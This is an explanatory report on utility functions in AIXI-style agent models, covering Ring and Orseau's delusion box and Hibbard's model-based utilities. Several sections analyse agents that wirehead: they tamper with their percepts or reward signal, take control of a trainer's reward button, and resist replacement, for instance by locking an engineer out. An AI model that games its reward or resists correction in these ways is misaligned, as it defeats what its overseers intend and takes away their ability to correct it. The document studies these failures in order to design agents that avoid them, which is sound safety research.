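# Utility functions over percepts and utility functions over the world in formal agent models

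## What is the difference between valuing percepts and valuing the world?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the mathematical theory of artificial agents, an agent receives inputs and takes the actions that maximize the expected value of its utility function. The theory does not specify what the function should take as its input. One design computes utility from the agent's percepts, which are whatever the agent receives from its environment, such as camera images or a reward signal. Another design computes utility from the state of the world as the agent models it, including things the agent may not be perceiving.

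An agent that values percepts can act differently from one that values the world. Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that a percept-maximizing agent would use a "delusion box" to rewrite its own percepts if it had one. Hibbard responded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by proposing utility functions that the agent computes from a learned model of its environment. Both arguments use the framework of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), which defines AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes reward.

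### The agent and its environment

At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action to the environment and the environment returns a percept. Hutter splits the percept into an ordinary observation, such as a video frame, and a numerical reward. The sequence of actions and percepts up to step t is the history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, where a stands for an action and e for a percept. The agent has no other information, so its next action is always some function of the history so far.

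Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes). The agent writes an action on one shared tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on a second shared tape, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The environment's work tape is important to the question of utility because it holds whatever the environment tracks to produce percepts. For example, it could hold the temperature of a room with no thermometer in view. A percept may reveal much of what is on the tape, or none of it.

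An environment program is a hypothesis about the world, written as a program that takes actions as input, returns percepts, and has internal states. A hidden variable is a part of those states that the agent does not perceive directly and has to infer.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", which interacts with its environment from the outside. The environment can send AIXI misleading percepts but cannot overwrite the rule by which it chooses actions, whereas a real robot's rule can be overwritten. The idealization is convenient here because it leaves the input channel as the only place where anything can go wrong between the world and the agent.

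### Prior, evidence and choice

The agent does not know which environment program is the true one, so it starts from a prior, which gives each program a weight before the agent has any evidence. Hutter's prior gives a program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is a formal version of Occam's razor.

The agent discards each deterministic program that, given the agent's actions, would not have returned the percepts in the history. It then rescales the weights of the rest. Suppose there are only three programs, 10, 11 and 12 bits long, with weights in the ratio 4:2:1. If the next percept contradicts the 10-bit program, the other two have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The same method works for stochastic environments because, as Hibbard notes, a distribution over deterministic programs can model them.

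To choose an action, the agent considers policies, which are rules that fix an action for every history. It picks the policy p with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

and takes that policy's next action. The sum runs over the programs q that are consistent with the history, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q between now and some planning horizon. The agent that does this is AIXI. The total matters: in a series of chess games with a reward only at the end of each win, an agent that looked no further than the next reward would play terribly, as Hutter remarks. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives an equivalent definition in one line, on which AIXI is the optimal policy in the "mixture environment", the weighted blend of all the environments under consideration.

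No computer can run AIXI, because the sum over all programs is uncomputable. AIXI is also optimal only in a narrow sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but others may do better in particular environments. Hutter illustrates this with two possible worlds, and no single agent can do well in both. In one, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are reversed.

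*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a result by Leike and Hutter about a "dogmatic" prior, which assigns high weight to environments where reward is zero forever once the agent departs from some fixed policy. If that policy yields adequate reward in the true environment, AIXI always follows it, even where departing would yield more, so it never takes the action that would refute its belief.

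AIXI is a reference point rather than a blueprint. It is useful here because neither limited computing power nor shallow planning can explain its behavior. If an agent of this type prefers a falsified percept to a true one, the explanation must lie in its prior or its utility function.

### What the utility function takes as input

Neither the learning nor the planning requires reward to be the quantity maximized, so one can replace V in the formula with the total of some other function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) does this rigorously for AIXI and allows any continuous utility function over interaction histories. The extension takes some care because some hypotheses in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts after finitely many steps. One then has to decide whether to interpret the end of the percepts as the agent's death, and assign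 a utility to the truncated history, or as ignorance about what comes next.

The utility functions in this literature differ in their inputs.

A percept-based utility function takes only the agent's percepts as input, u(e₁…eₜ). In the simplest case, reward maximization, the function returns the reward in the latest percept. A function that returns 1 when the camera shows a finished puzzle and 0 otherwise is also percept-based, because it tests only observations.

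A history-based utility, u(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ), depends on actions as well as percepts. A designer who wants to penalize the agent for each unit of fuel it chooses to burn needs this form if fuel use doesn't appear in the percepts. Any percept-based utility is also trivially history-based, because it is a function of the history that ignores the actions.

The inputs to a world-directed utility function include states of a modeled environment that the agent may not perceive. Such a function has the form u(h, z), where h is the history and z is a sequence of internal states of an environment program. Because the agent does not observe z, it has to average the utility over the possible state sequences, weighted by their probabilities given h. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are a version of this for an agent that learns its model along the way. He points out that such a function depends on the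 agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent learns the model from both.

### A greenhouse with two actions

Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse. Its only percept is a camera image of a thermometer, which reads either "warm" or "cold". The agent acts once and then receives one percept. It can heat the greenhouse, in which case the plants are warm with probability 0.8 and the thermometer is accurate. Or it can cover the thermometer with a picture that reads "warm", in which case the plants are warm with probability 0.2, because some nights they need no heating.

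One utility function gives 1 for a reading of "warm" and 0 for "cold". The other gives 1 if the plants are warm and 0 if they are cold.

| Action | Plants warm, reading "warm" | Plants cold, reading "cold" | Plants cold, reading "warm" | Expected utility over readings | Expected utility over plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

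The agent with a utility function over readings covers the thermometer with a picture of a warm reading, while the agent with a utility function over plants turns on the heat. The two functions assign the same value to heating, because the plants are warm whenever an accurate thermometer gives a warm reading. They disagree only when the plants are cold and the reading is warm. A designer who tested both agents in a greenhouse without such a picture would see no difference between them.

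A history-based utility can also favor heating. Suppose a function assigns 1 to a reading of "warm" that follows heating, and 0 to anything else. Its expected utility is 0.8 for heating and 0 for covering. This function ranks the two actions as the utility over plants does, but it attaches value to a procedure. In a mild week, the plants might stay warm with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does. The utility over plants then gives both actions an expected utility of 0.95, because it does not penalize use of the picture in itself. The history-based function gives 0.95 for heating but still gives 0 for covering.

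Defining a utility function over the world doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because what is in front of the camera is also part of the world's state. A utility function that returns 1 whenever that object reads "warm" is world-directed by the definition above, but it gives 0.8 and 1, the same values as the utility function over readings. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows this formally with an agent whose states include a delusion that fixes its reward at 1. A utility function over those states can return the reward after the delusion, which makes the deluded states rank highest. The greenhouse agent heated because its utility function was defined over the plants rather than some other part of the modeled world.

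### Wanting it to seem so and wanting it to be so

People make a similar distinction between wanting things to seem a certain way and wanting them to be that way. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that gives a person any experience they like while they float in a tank, convinced that it is all really happening. He thought that we would refuse to plug in for life and that we therefore care about more than our experiences. His 1989 version describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose children secretly detest him. The man enjoys his life, but Nozick writes of the things he takes pleasure in that "he wants them to be so". Most people asked about the machine do refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84 percent in a study by Weijers and 71 percent in one by Hindriks and Douven. In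 PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, about 77 percent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter and 13 percent would. It is less clear what the refusals show. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) attributes them at least partly to risk aversion and attachment to the status quo, based on an inverted scenario in which participants hear that their present lives are the simulation and may choose to unplug. This dispute is about what humans value, and it doesn't affect the distinction between valuing percepts and valuing the world. A formal agent's values don't need to be surveyed, because the designer writes down its utility function.

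### What the agent values and what it can know

Nozick separated his question from the question of whether you can know that you are not already plugged in. The same separation applies to the greenhouse. If the two agents have the same prior and the same history, they have the same beliefs, because their only evidence is their percepts and the record of their own actions. If both cover the thermometer, both assign probability 0.8 to the plants being cold. So the agent with a utility over readings need not be fooled by its own picture. It has the probability right, but that probability does not enter into its utility.

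The agent with a utility function over plants has no special access to plants. It heats, receives the percept "warm", and infers that the plants are warm because, in its model, an uncovered thermometer is accurate. Hibbard describes himself in a similar way. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges how happy they are using a mental model that he inferred from observations.

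One agent therefore values the percept itself, while the other uses it as evidence, which can still raise its expected utility. Suppose the plant-directed agent has turned on the heat and can then light a backup stove, which is certain to warm cold plants but reduces utility by 0.1. With a truthful thermometer, it lights the stove only after a reading of "cold", which has probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. With the thermometer covered, its expected utility is 0.9 if it always lights the stove and 0.8 if it never does. The truthful reading therefore raises the agent's expected utility by 0.08, so the agent would give up a little warmth to keep the picture from covering the thermometer.

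But the plant-directed agent can be wrong about its utility, while the agent with a utility over readings cannot. If a visitor pastes the picture over the thermometer at night, the plant-directed agent sees "warm", concludes that the plants are warm, and assigns a utility that doesn't match their actual condition. The agent with a utility over readings may mispredict its next percept, but once "warm" arrives, the utility of that percept is 1 whatever the state of the plants. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that a model-based utility needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems. For example, a man who models the pistol on the table as a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply, but the man would discover his mistake, whereas the plant-directed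 agent might not. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) further concedes that errors in the environment model cause errors in the utility function, and that even a good model is only an approximation because the agent's history and computing resources are limited. It proposes that the agent keep recomputing the model, and the utility with it, as its history and computing resources grow.

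## Why would a percept-maximizing agent tamper with its own percepts?

Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that tampering does not depend on the particulars of the greenhouse example, where the agent with a utility over readings had a picture at hand and knew exactly what it would do. They gave four idealized agents with different utility functions a device for rewriting their own percepts, and concluded that three of the four would use it constantly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, so the conclusion depends on the strength of each step.

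### Wireheading

This behavior is usually called wireheading. An agent wireheads when it manipulates the signal that measures its success instead of bringing about what its designers wanted to measure. The name refers to wires in the brain. Hibbard cites a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and found that the current by itself worked as a reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied the idea to AIXI before Ring and Orseau did. Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013), in a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, trace his argument to a post on the SL4 mailing list, apparently from January 2005. He argued that AIXI's users would try to train it through its reward channel, but AIXI would be able to find ways to control that channel and would then not do what they were training it to do.

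Suppose a trainer presses a button, which sends a reward of 1, whenever the agent has tidied a room. Some environment programs in AIXI's prior return the reward when the room is tidy, and others return it when the button is pressed. Both kinds fit the agent's history until one event happens without the other, perhaps because the trainer leans on the button by accident. After that, only the programs that return the reward for a button press still fit, and the best policy is to get the button pressed as often as possible. A weak agent does this by tidying rooms, so the training seems to work. An agent that can overpower the trainer or reach the wiring may instead get more reward by taking control of the button or the signal it sends.

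Hutter wrote in his 2005 book on AIXI that the agent might hack into its reward feedback, but would probably resist doing so because it is unlikely to help the agent survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs. His argument depends on tampering harming the agent later. It does not apply to the agents Ring and Orseau begin with, because nothing in the environment can harm them.

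### The delusion box

The framework is Hutter's, but it doesn't specify a particular utility function. Each agent also has a horizon function, which gives the weight it puts on utility at each later step.

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box that sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step, the inner environment emits an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives d(oᵉ) as its percept. The agent chooses d through its actions. Each action is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where d is a program for the box and aᵉ is an ordinary action sent to the inner environment. At the start, d is the identity function, so the box leaves every observation unchanged.

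In the greenhouse, aᵉ might be "turn on the heat" and d might be "replace every image with one that reads 'warm'". An agent with a delusion box can heat the greenhouse and alter its percepts in the same step, whereas the earlier greenhouse agent had to choose between heating and covering the thermometer.

The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau first describe a simpler failure, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles. The robot's sensors are accurate, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing and could fix the problem by rewarding the robot for reaching new places. No such fix works against the box. If a utility function takes only percepts as input, some sequence of percepts maximizes it, and the agent can have the box output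 that sequence. Changing the utility function only changes which sequence the agent needs to produce.

The box also makes tampering easy. The agent gives up nothing by running a program on it, and the inner environment cannot read the program, so nobody there can notice the tampering or object to it. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box as high a probability as the argument needs. Their statements therefore describe what an agent does after it has found the box, and do not show that every learning agent would find it. The dogmatic priors mentioned earlier, under which AIXI never tests some of its beliefs, suggest that some agents would not.

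The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions:

| Agent | Utility at a given step | Weight on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward in the latest percept, between 0 and 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal | 1 at the step when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step |
| Prediction | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
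| Knowledge | Minus the total prior weight of the environment programs that fit the history | All on one step in the distant future |

The reward and goal agents have percept-based utilities. The utilities of the prediction and knowledge agents are history-based, as this report uses the term, because they also depend on the agent's actions. Whether an environment program fits the history depends on both what the agent did and what it perceived.

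### How sure the reward agent has to be

The reward agent can program the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability P it assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists but the agent leaves it alone.

If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and might get nothing otherwise, so the value of trying is at least P · 1.

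If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it gets r per step. If there is no box, it gets at most 1. The value of leaving the box alone is therefore at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is certain to use the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The greenhouse agent could expect 0.8 from heating, so its threshold would be about 0.83. An agent that does well at its task needs to be more certain of the box before it gives up the task. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so an agent that is certain of the box will still use it. The designer can't prevent this by offering more reward for the task than the box does,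 because the box can already output the maximum reward.

These numbers are upper limits, because the derivation makes two assumptions that probably understate the value of trying the box. It assumes that an agent that tries the box and finds nothing earns 0, and that an agent that doesn't try earns the maximum in a world without a box. If the agent instead earns the same average reward r from its task whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt lowers its reward by 0.1 per step, the value of trying is P + (1 − P)(r − 0.1) and the value of not trying is r. The probability above which the agent tries the box then falls from 0.67 to about 0.17 when r = 0.5, and from 0.91 to 0.5 when r = 0.9. If a failed attempt doesn't lower its reward at all, any positive probability is enough.

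### Goals and predictions

The goal agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. A goal that takes n steps is worth 2^(−n). Let s be the length of the shortest sequence of percepts that satisfies the goal, and let l be the number of steps the agent would need without the box. Using the box is worth at least P · 2^(−s), while working toward the goal in the inner environment is worth 2^(−l). So the agent uses the box no later than when

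P > 2^(s − l).

Suppose the goal is for the camera to show a finished jigsaw puzzle. A single image satisfies this, so s = 1. If the puzzle takes five steps to put together, the agent uses the box once P is greater than 2^(−4), or 1/16. If it takes 20 steps, the threshold is 2^(−19), or about one in 500,000. The designer could demand more evidence, such as three images of the pieces going in, which would raise the threshold for a five-step puzzle to 1/4. If the goal requires an image from each of the five steps, then s = l and the threshold is 1, so the agent saves no time by using the box.

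In this argument, the goal agent prefers the box only because the box is faster. The formula assumes that the agent will certainly finish the puzzle if it tries. If the agent might drop a piece, the box has a second advantage, and requiring a longer film doesn't remove it. With s = l and a 0.9 probability of finishing the real puzzle, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 0.9.

The prediction agent uses the box for a different reason, to avoid prediction errors. It predicts whichever percept has the highest probability given the history. Each time it is wrong, it can discard at least half of the weight of the remaining environment programs. An agent that starts with weight 2^(−100) on the true program can therefore make about 100 errors before it learns to predict that program. The programs that contain a delusion box have a larger total weight, because the true program is only one of them.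 If their total weight is 2^(−10), the agent needs only about 10 errors to become convinced that it has a box. It can then keep watching the inner environment and make up to 90 more errors, or have the box show a blank screen forever and make none. According to Ring and Orseau, it switches to the blank screen as soon as it believes the box exists.

This is the loosest of the three arguments. An agent that believes there is a box may not know how to program it, and may need to make further errors to find out. The box can also save the agent at most those 90 errors, because once the agent has learned the true program, it can predict the inner environment perfectly too. But the agent has no reason to accept even one avoidable error, since it doesn't value learning about the inner environment for its own sake.

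### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is the exception

The knowledge agent tries to build a history that rules out as many environment programs as possible. A percept can rule out a program only if that program would have returned a different percept. When the agent sets the box to show a blank screen, every program with a box returns a blank screen, so the agent learns nothing about which of them is true.

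Suppose the agent is sure that it has a box that can alter its percepts, and there are eight possible inner environments with a weight of 1/8 each. If it blanks the screen, all eight remain possible, and its utility is −1, the negative of their total weight. If it leaves the screen alone and receives three percepts that each eliminate half of the remaining candidates, one candidate is left and its utility is −1/8. Having the box output something more interesting than a blank screen would not help, because the agent wrote the program and already knows what the output will be. The agent could have the box turn every image upside down, since this preserves all the information, but that would barely deceive it.

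Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box" (Statement 4), which leaves room for occasional use. This optimal agent already knows the true environment program and uses it to predict the result of each action. It still measures knowledge by the original prior, so it picks the actions that would teach the most to a learner who started from that prior. The statement does not cover the learning agent, which has to plan without knowing the true program. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly, and their discussion names it as the only one of the four learning agents that avoids constant use of the box. This may well be right, but it depends on their expectation that learning agents converge to their optimal versions, which they do not prove.

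They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their argument supports this much less than it supports the claim about the box. A knowledge-seeking agent in the greenhouse would leave the thermometer uncovered, but it might also freeze some of the plants and roast the others to find out what happens. It also has no preference for knowledge that people would find valuable. Each new digit in an endless list of random digits rules out a large share of the remaining deterministic programs, so the agent might do very well by its own standard just by reading the list.

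The exception, the knowledge agent, shows that an agent can leave its percepts alone without having a utility function over the world. Its utility is a function of its history, like those of the other three agents. It keeps its percept channel open because only an open channel can give it the kind of history it values.

### Is the reward agent deluded?

The reward agent has no false belief, although the word "delusion" suggests one, just as the greenhouse agent was not fooled by its own picture. The reward agent's percept contains information besides the reward, and the agent can program the box to change only the reward. In a greenhouse with a second camera pointed at the plants, it could watch them freeze while it received a reward of 1.

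The goal and prediction agents do lose sight of the world, because their utilities depend on their observations and so they have to replace the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users than the reward agent is, since the reward agent can still reason and take in information. But an agent that can't see the world isn't necessarily deluded. A goal agent that has the box show it a finished puzzle has a record of the program it sent to the box, so it need not believe that the puzzle is finished. If it could forget the program, it would be deluded, like the person in Nozick's tank.

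The agent makes no mistake by its own standard, because its utility is the reward it receives, and it receives the maximum. In Ring and Orseau's words, it is "just doing its job". They add that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. This is Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will do better by its utility function. The proof requirement would not stop the agent from using the box, because doing so increases its utility.

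The designer, rather than the agent, might be deluded, by looking at a graph of the agent's rewards and thinking that the plants are doing well. For the plants themselves to count, the agent would need a utility function that takes the state of the inner environment as input, which Hibbard's reply would supply.

### Agents whose code can change

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box, because they can't die. The LessWrong dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object inside the world it is trying to learn about. Its code could therefore be overwritten, a possibility that Ring and Orseau add in the second half of their paper.

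The agent's code is now stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. At each step, the agent sends a program for the box, an ordinary action, and a proposed new version of its own code. The environment returns a percept and the code that will run next, which might be the old code, the agent's proposed version, or something else. An agent "dies" in this setting when the environment replaces its code with code that no longer pursues its utility function.

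For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It has some reason to explore, since understanding dangers helps it avoid them, but in some environments it stops exploring altogether. For example, action 1 might be safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes action 0 again, so it will never find out if action 0 later becomes harmless.

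Ring and Orseau argue, as their main result, that the reward agent can come to behave exactly like the survival agent when two conditions hold. First, the environment can replace the agent's code only with that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. Second, the box can change the agent's reward without blocking any information from the inner environment, so the agent can keep watching for threats.

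Under these conditions, the optimal reward agent always sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact. If the environment replaces its code, the simpleton sets the reward to 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents have the same utility and the same horizon, so they choose the same actions.

An agent with a reward of 1 at every step can still have a lot to do. Suppose it plans 100 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 1 percent chance that an engineer permanently replaces it with the simpleton. Its expected total reward is about 63. If it could lower the chance to 0.1 percent by locking the engineer out, its expected total would be about 95. Since it already gets the maximum reward at each step, it can increase its total only by keeping control of the box for more steps. An agent that had to earn its reward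 by doing a task would also value its survival, but it would sometimes accept a risk in order to do the task better, which the agent with the box has no reason to do.

Hutter's comparison with hard drugs does not fit this agent well. Drugs can ruin a person's health and judgment, so someone who cares about the future has a reason to avoid them. The box leaves the reward agent able to observe, reason and act as well as before. Using the box does not shorten the agent's life, and it gives the agent a strong reason to prolong that life.

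Ring and Orseau say that the special case "bears a more general meaning", and that reward agents would act like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. But the result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. Suppose the environment might replace the agent with a very simple program that sets the box to 1 forever. The survival agent would resist, but the reward agent would not object, because the reward would stay at 1. The reward agent values its code only because that code keeps the reward high, so it would resist an engineer who planned to shut off the reward, but not necessarily one who planned to replace the agent with something that kept the reward on. The formal equivalence also covers only the optimal agent that already knows its environment, though Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would act similarly.

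Unlike the reward agent, the goal agent generally has to replace what it observes to use the box, and then it cannot see threats coming. Ring and Orseau think it might find a safe state first and use the box there, or pursue its goal in the inner environment without the box. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the real goal is itself dangerous, the box becomes more attractive.

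The prediction agent has a similar problem. In its special case, the simpleton passes the true observations through the box, which would cause many prediction errors in a complex world, so the agent also wants to keep its code intact. But it can only learn how to do so by looking at the world, and looking leads to the errors it is trying to avoid.

The knowledge agent also has to protect its code, because it must keep choosing actions intelligently to learn, and the threat of death makes it more cautious. But it does not become a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show the difference with a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. After the environment replaces its code, this agent receives only a predictable 0, so it cannot be surprised. But keeping its code intact does not guarantee a surprise at every step, so the agent still has to look for surprises.

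## How do Hibbard's model-based utility functions work?

The knowledge-seeking agent does not tamper with its percepts because it values only information. Hibbard wanted a method that would also work for agents with other goals, and he found it by examining his own motives. He judges his dogs' happiness with a mental model, so a false percept of happy dogs would only make that model less accurate. Films on television do not mislead him about the dogs because he knows that films are make-believe, so what he sees in them changes his model of a fictional world, not the real one.

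Hibbard proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the model's internal states. As he acknowledges, designers commonly define utility in terms of a model's internal states when they program the model themselves. His proposal extends this method to agents that have to learn the model.

### Inferring the model

AIXI keeps every environment program that fits its history. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one, which may make random choices. Let ρ(q) be the prior of a program q, and let P(h | q) be the probability that q returns the percepts in the history h when it receives the actions in h. The agent's model is

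λ(h) = the program q with the largest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q).

By Bayes' theorem, this is the program with the highest probability given the history. The prior again favors short programs, so a longer program has to fit the history better to be the most probable.

In one of Hibbard's illustrations, a program returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It would produce the percepts 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125. If the fair program is two bits shorter, its prior is four times as large, so the agent adopts it. If the agent then receives more percepts and 24 of the first 30 are 1s, the biased program's probability of producing those 30 is more than 300 times the fair program's, so the agent switches to the biased program.

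An agent that keeps only a single program may plan with one that is probably false. If three programs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the agent adopts the first and plans as if it were certain. It sees no benefit in a percept that would tell the three apart, because it makes all its predictions with one of them. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training period, lasting until some time step M, in which a different utility function rewards it for learning the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility for this purpose. After step M, the agent switches to its "mature" utility function, although in many real settings it should keep alternating between the two.

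Hibbard's way of computing utility must explain why his agent avoids the delusion box. The agent's reliance on a single stochastic program does not explain it because, as he points out, Ring and Orseau's arguments work equally well for agents that predict with one.

Hibbard concedes in his 2012 paper that no known algorithm finds the best program. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* shows that a finite search is enough if the programs have finite memory. For any history, there is a program that simply lists the percepts and therefore fits them perfectly. If this program is n bits long, no longer program can beat it, so the agent only has to check programs of up to n bits. This proves that the model is computable but does not give a practical way to find it, since there are more than 10³⁰ programs to check if the listing program is 100 bits long.

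### Averaging utility over hidden states

Let z be a possible sequence of the internal states of the model q, and let u_q(h, z) be the utility that the designer's function assigns to the history h together with z. Since the agent doesn't know which z occurred, it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

The sum runs over all state sequences, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given the history and the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains how to calculate this probability. For each z, the agent multiplies the probability that the model passes through z, given the agent's actions, by the probability that the model then produces the percepts the agent received. The agent then rescales these products so that they add up to 1.

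In the greenhouse, suppose the agent turns on the heat and the thermometer reads "warm". Before the reading, the probability that the plants were warm was 0.8. An uncovered thermometer never reads "warm" when they are cold, so the probability rises to 1 and the utility of this history is 1. Suppose instead that the agent covers the thermometer with the picture. The probability that the plants are warm is 0.2, and the agent will see "warm" whether or not they are. Seeing "warm" therefore leaves the probability at 0.2, and the utility of this history is 0.2.

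The percept is the same in both histories, so a utility function that takes only percepts would have to give both the same value. The function must also take actions as inputs, because the agent needs its record of what it did to judge how much evidence a reading of "warm" provides. Hibbard argues that if utility did not depend on actions, the agent could not take into account that some actions prevent it from observing the environment.

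### A variable the agent never observes

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either 1 or 0. At every step they change as follows:

- The new s is 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and otherwise it is 0. With probability 0.01, a flip occurs and s takes the opposite value.
- The new r is a copy of the old s.
- The new v is a copy of the old r.

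The agent perceives s and v but never r. Unless there is a flip, the world repeats itself every seven steps:

| Step | s | r | v | Percept (s, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The agent's actions do not affect these variables. At each step, it guesses the value of r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also turn on a delusion box, which replaces both readings with values of its choice.

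The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so the function identifies r by a description, as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. How an agent matches such a description to its model is a separate problem. The designer also has to assume that there is exactly one such variable. Hibbard accepts that his approach fails if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but he argues that other designs also need some knowledge. For example, someone who relies on a reward signal assumes that it accurately reflects what the agent should be doing.

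The agent can begin to infer that r exists because the percept (1, 0) is sometimes followed by (0, 0) and sometimes by (1, 1), so the current percept does not determine the next one. It can also experiment by turning the box on for a few steps and then off again. The readings usually resume where they would have been without the interruption, so something other than the readings must keep track of the cycle. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, too few for a cycle of seven, so there must be at least three variables. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate models of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

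Hibbard presents this as an argument rather than a proof, because chance can mislead the agent. For instance, the flips might coincide with one of its actions, and it might conclude that the action causes them. He claims only that the agent is very likely to learn the true model if the training period is long enough.

Once it has the model, the agent can guess r without error as long as the box is off, because each r is a copy of the previous s, which the agent has just seen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the accuracy as 0.99, but the example's rules imply it is 1, because the agent sees a flip in s one step before the flip reaches r.

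If the box is on, the agent has to guess r from the last state it knew. After 50 unobserved steps, the probability of no flips is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The agent's guess is more reliable than that, because some flips do not affect the current value of r and others cancel out. A flip reverses s immediately and two, three and four steps later, and this pattern repeats every seven steps, so only 29 of the 50 possible flips can affect the answer. The guess is right if an even number of those 29 occurred, which has probability (1 + 0.98^29)/2, or about 0.78.

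| Steps with the box on | Probability of no flip | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

With the box on, the probability of a correct guess falls to 0.5 in the long run, whatever readings the agent chooses to show itself, compared with 1 when the box is off. The agent therefore leaves the box off, as Hibbard concludes. A single step with the box on would lower its expected utility by only 0.01, but the agent avoids even this small loss because it would gain nothing from using the box.

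The example is also a fairly easy case of a hidden variable. The agent never perceives r directly, but it sees the same value in s one step earlier and in v one step later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls Hibbard's approach "belief-based rewards" and discusses when it can work more generally. A model trained to predict the agent's percepts only has to represent what some future percept could reveal. Suppose Hibbard's world had a fourth variable that never affected the agent's percepts. The shortest program that fit the history would leave it out, so a utility function about that variable would have nothing in the model to refer to.

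*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the favorable case with an agent that collects diamonds on a grid. The agent can see four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward that counts the diamonds in view is highest when the agent has covered its whole view with fakes. But the view starts out clear, and the agent can clear it again later, so keeping track of where the real diamonds are helps a model predict future views. A reward function can then use that part of the model, though if it misinterprets the model, the agent might exploit the error.

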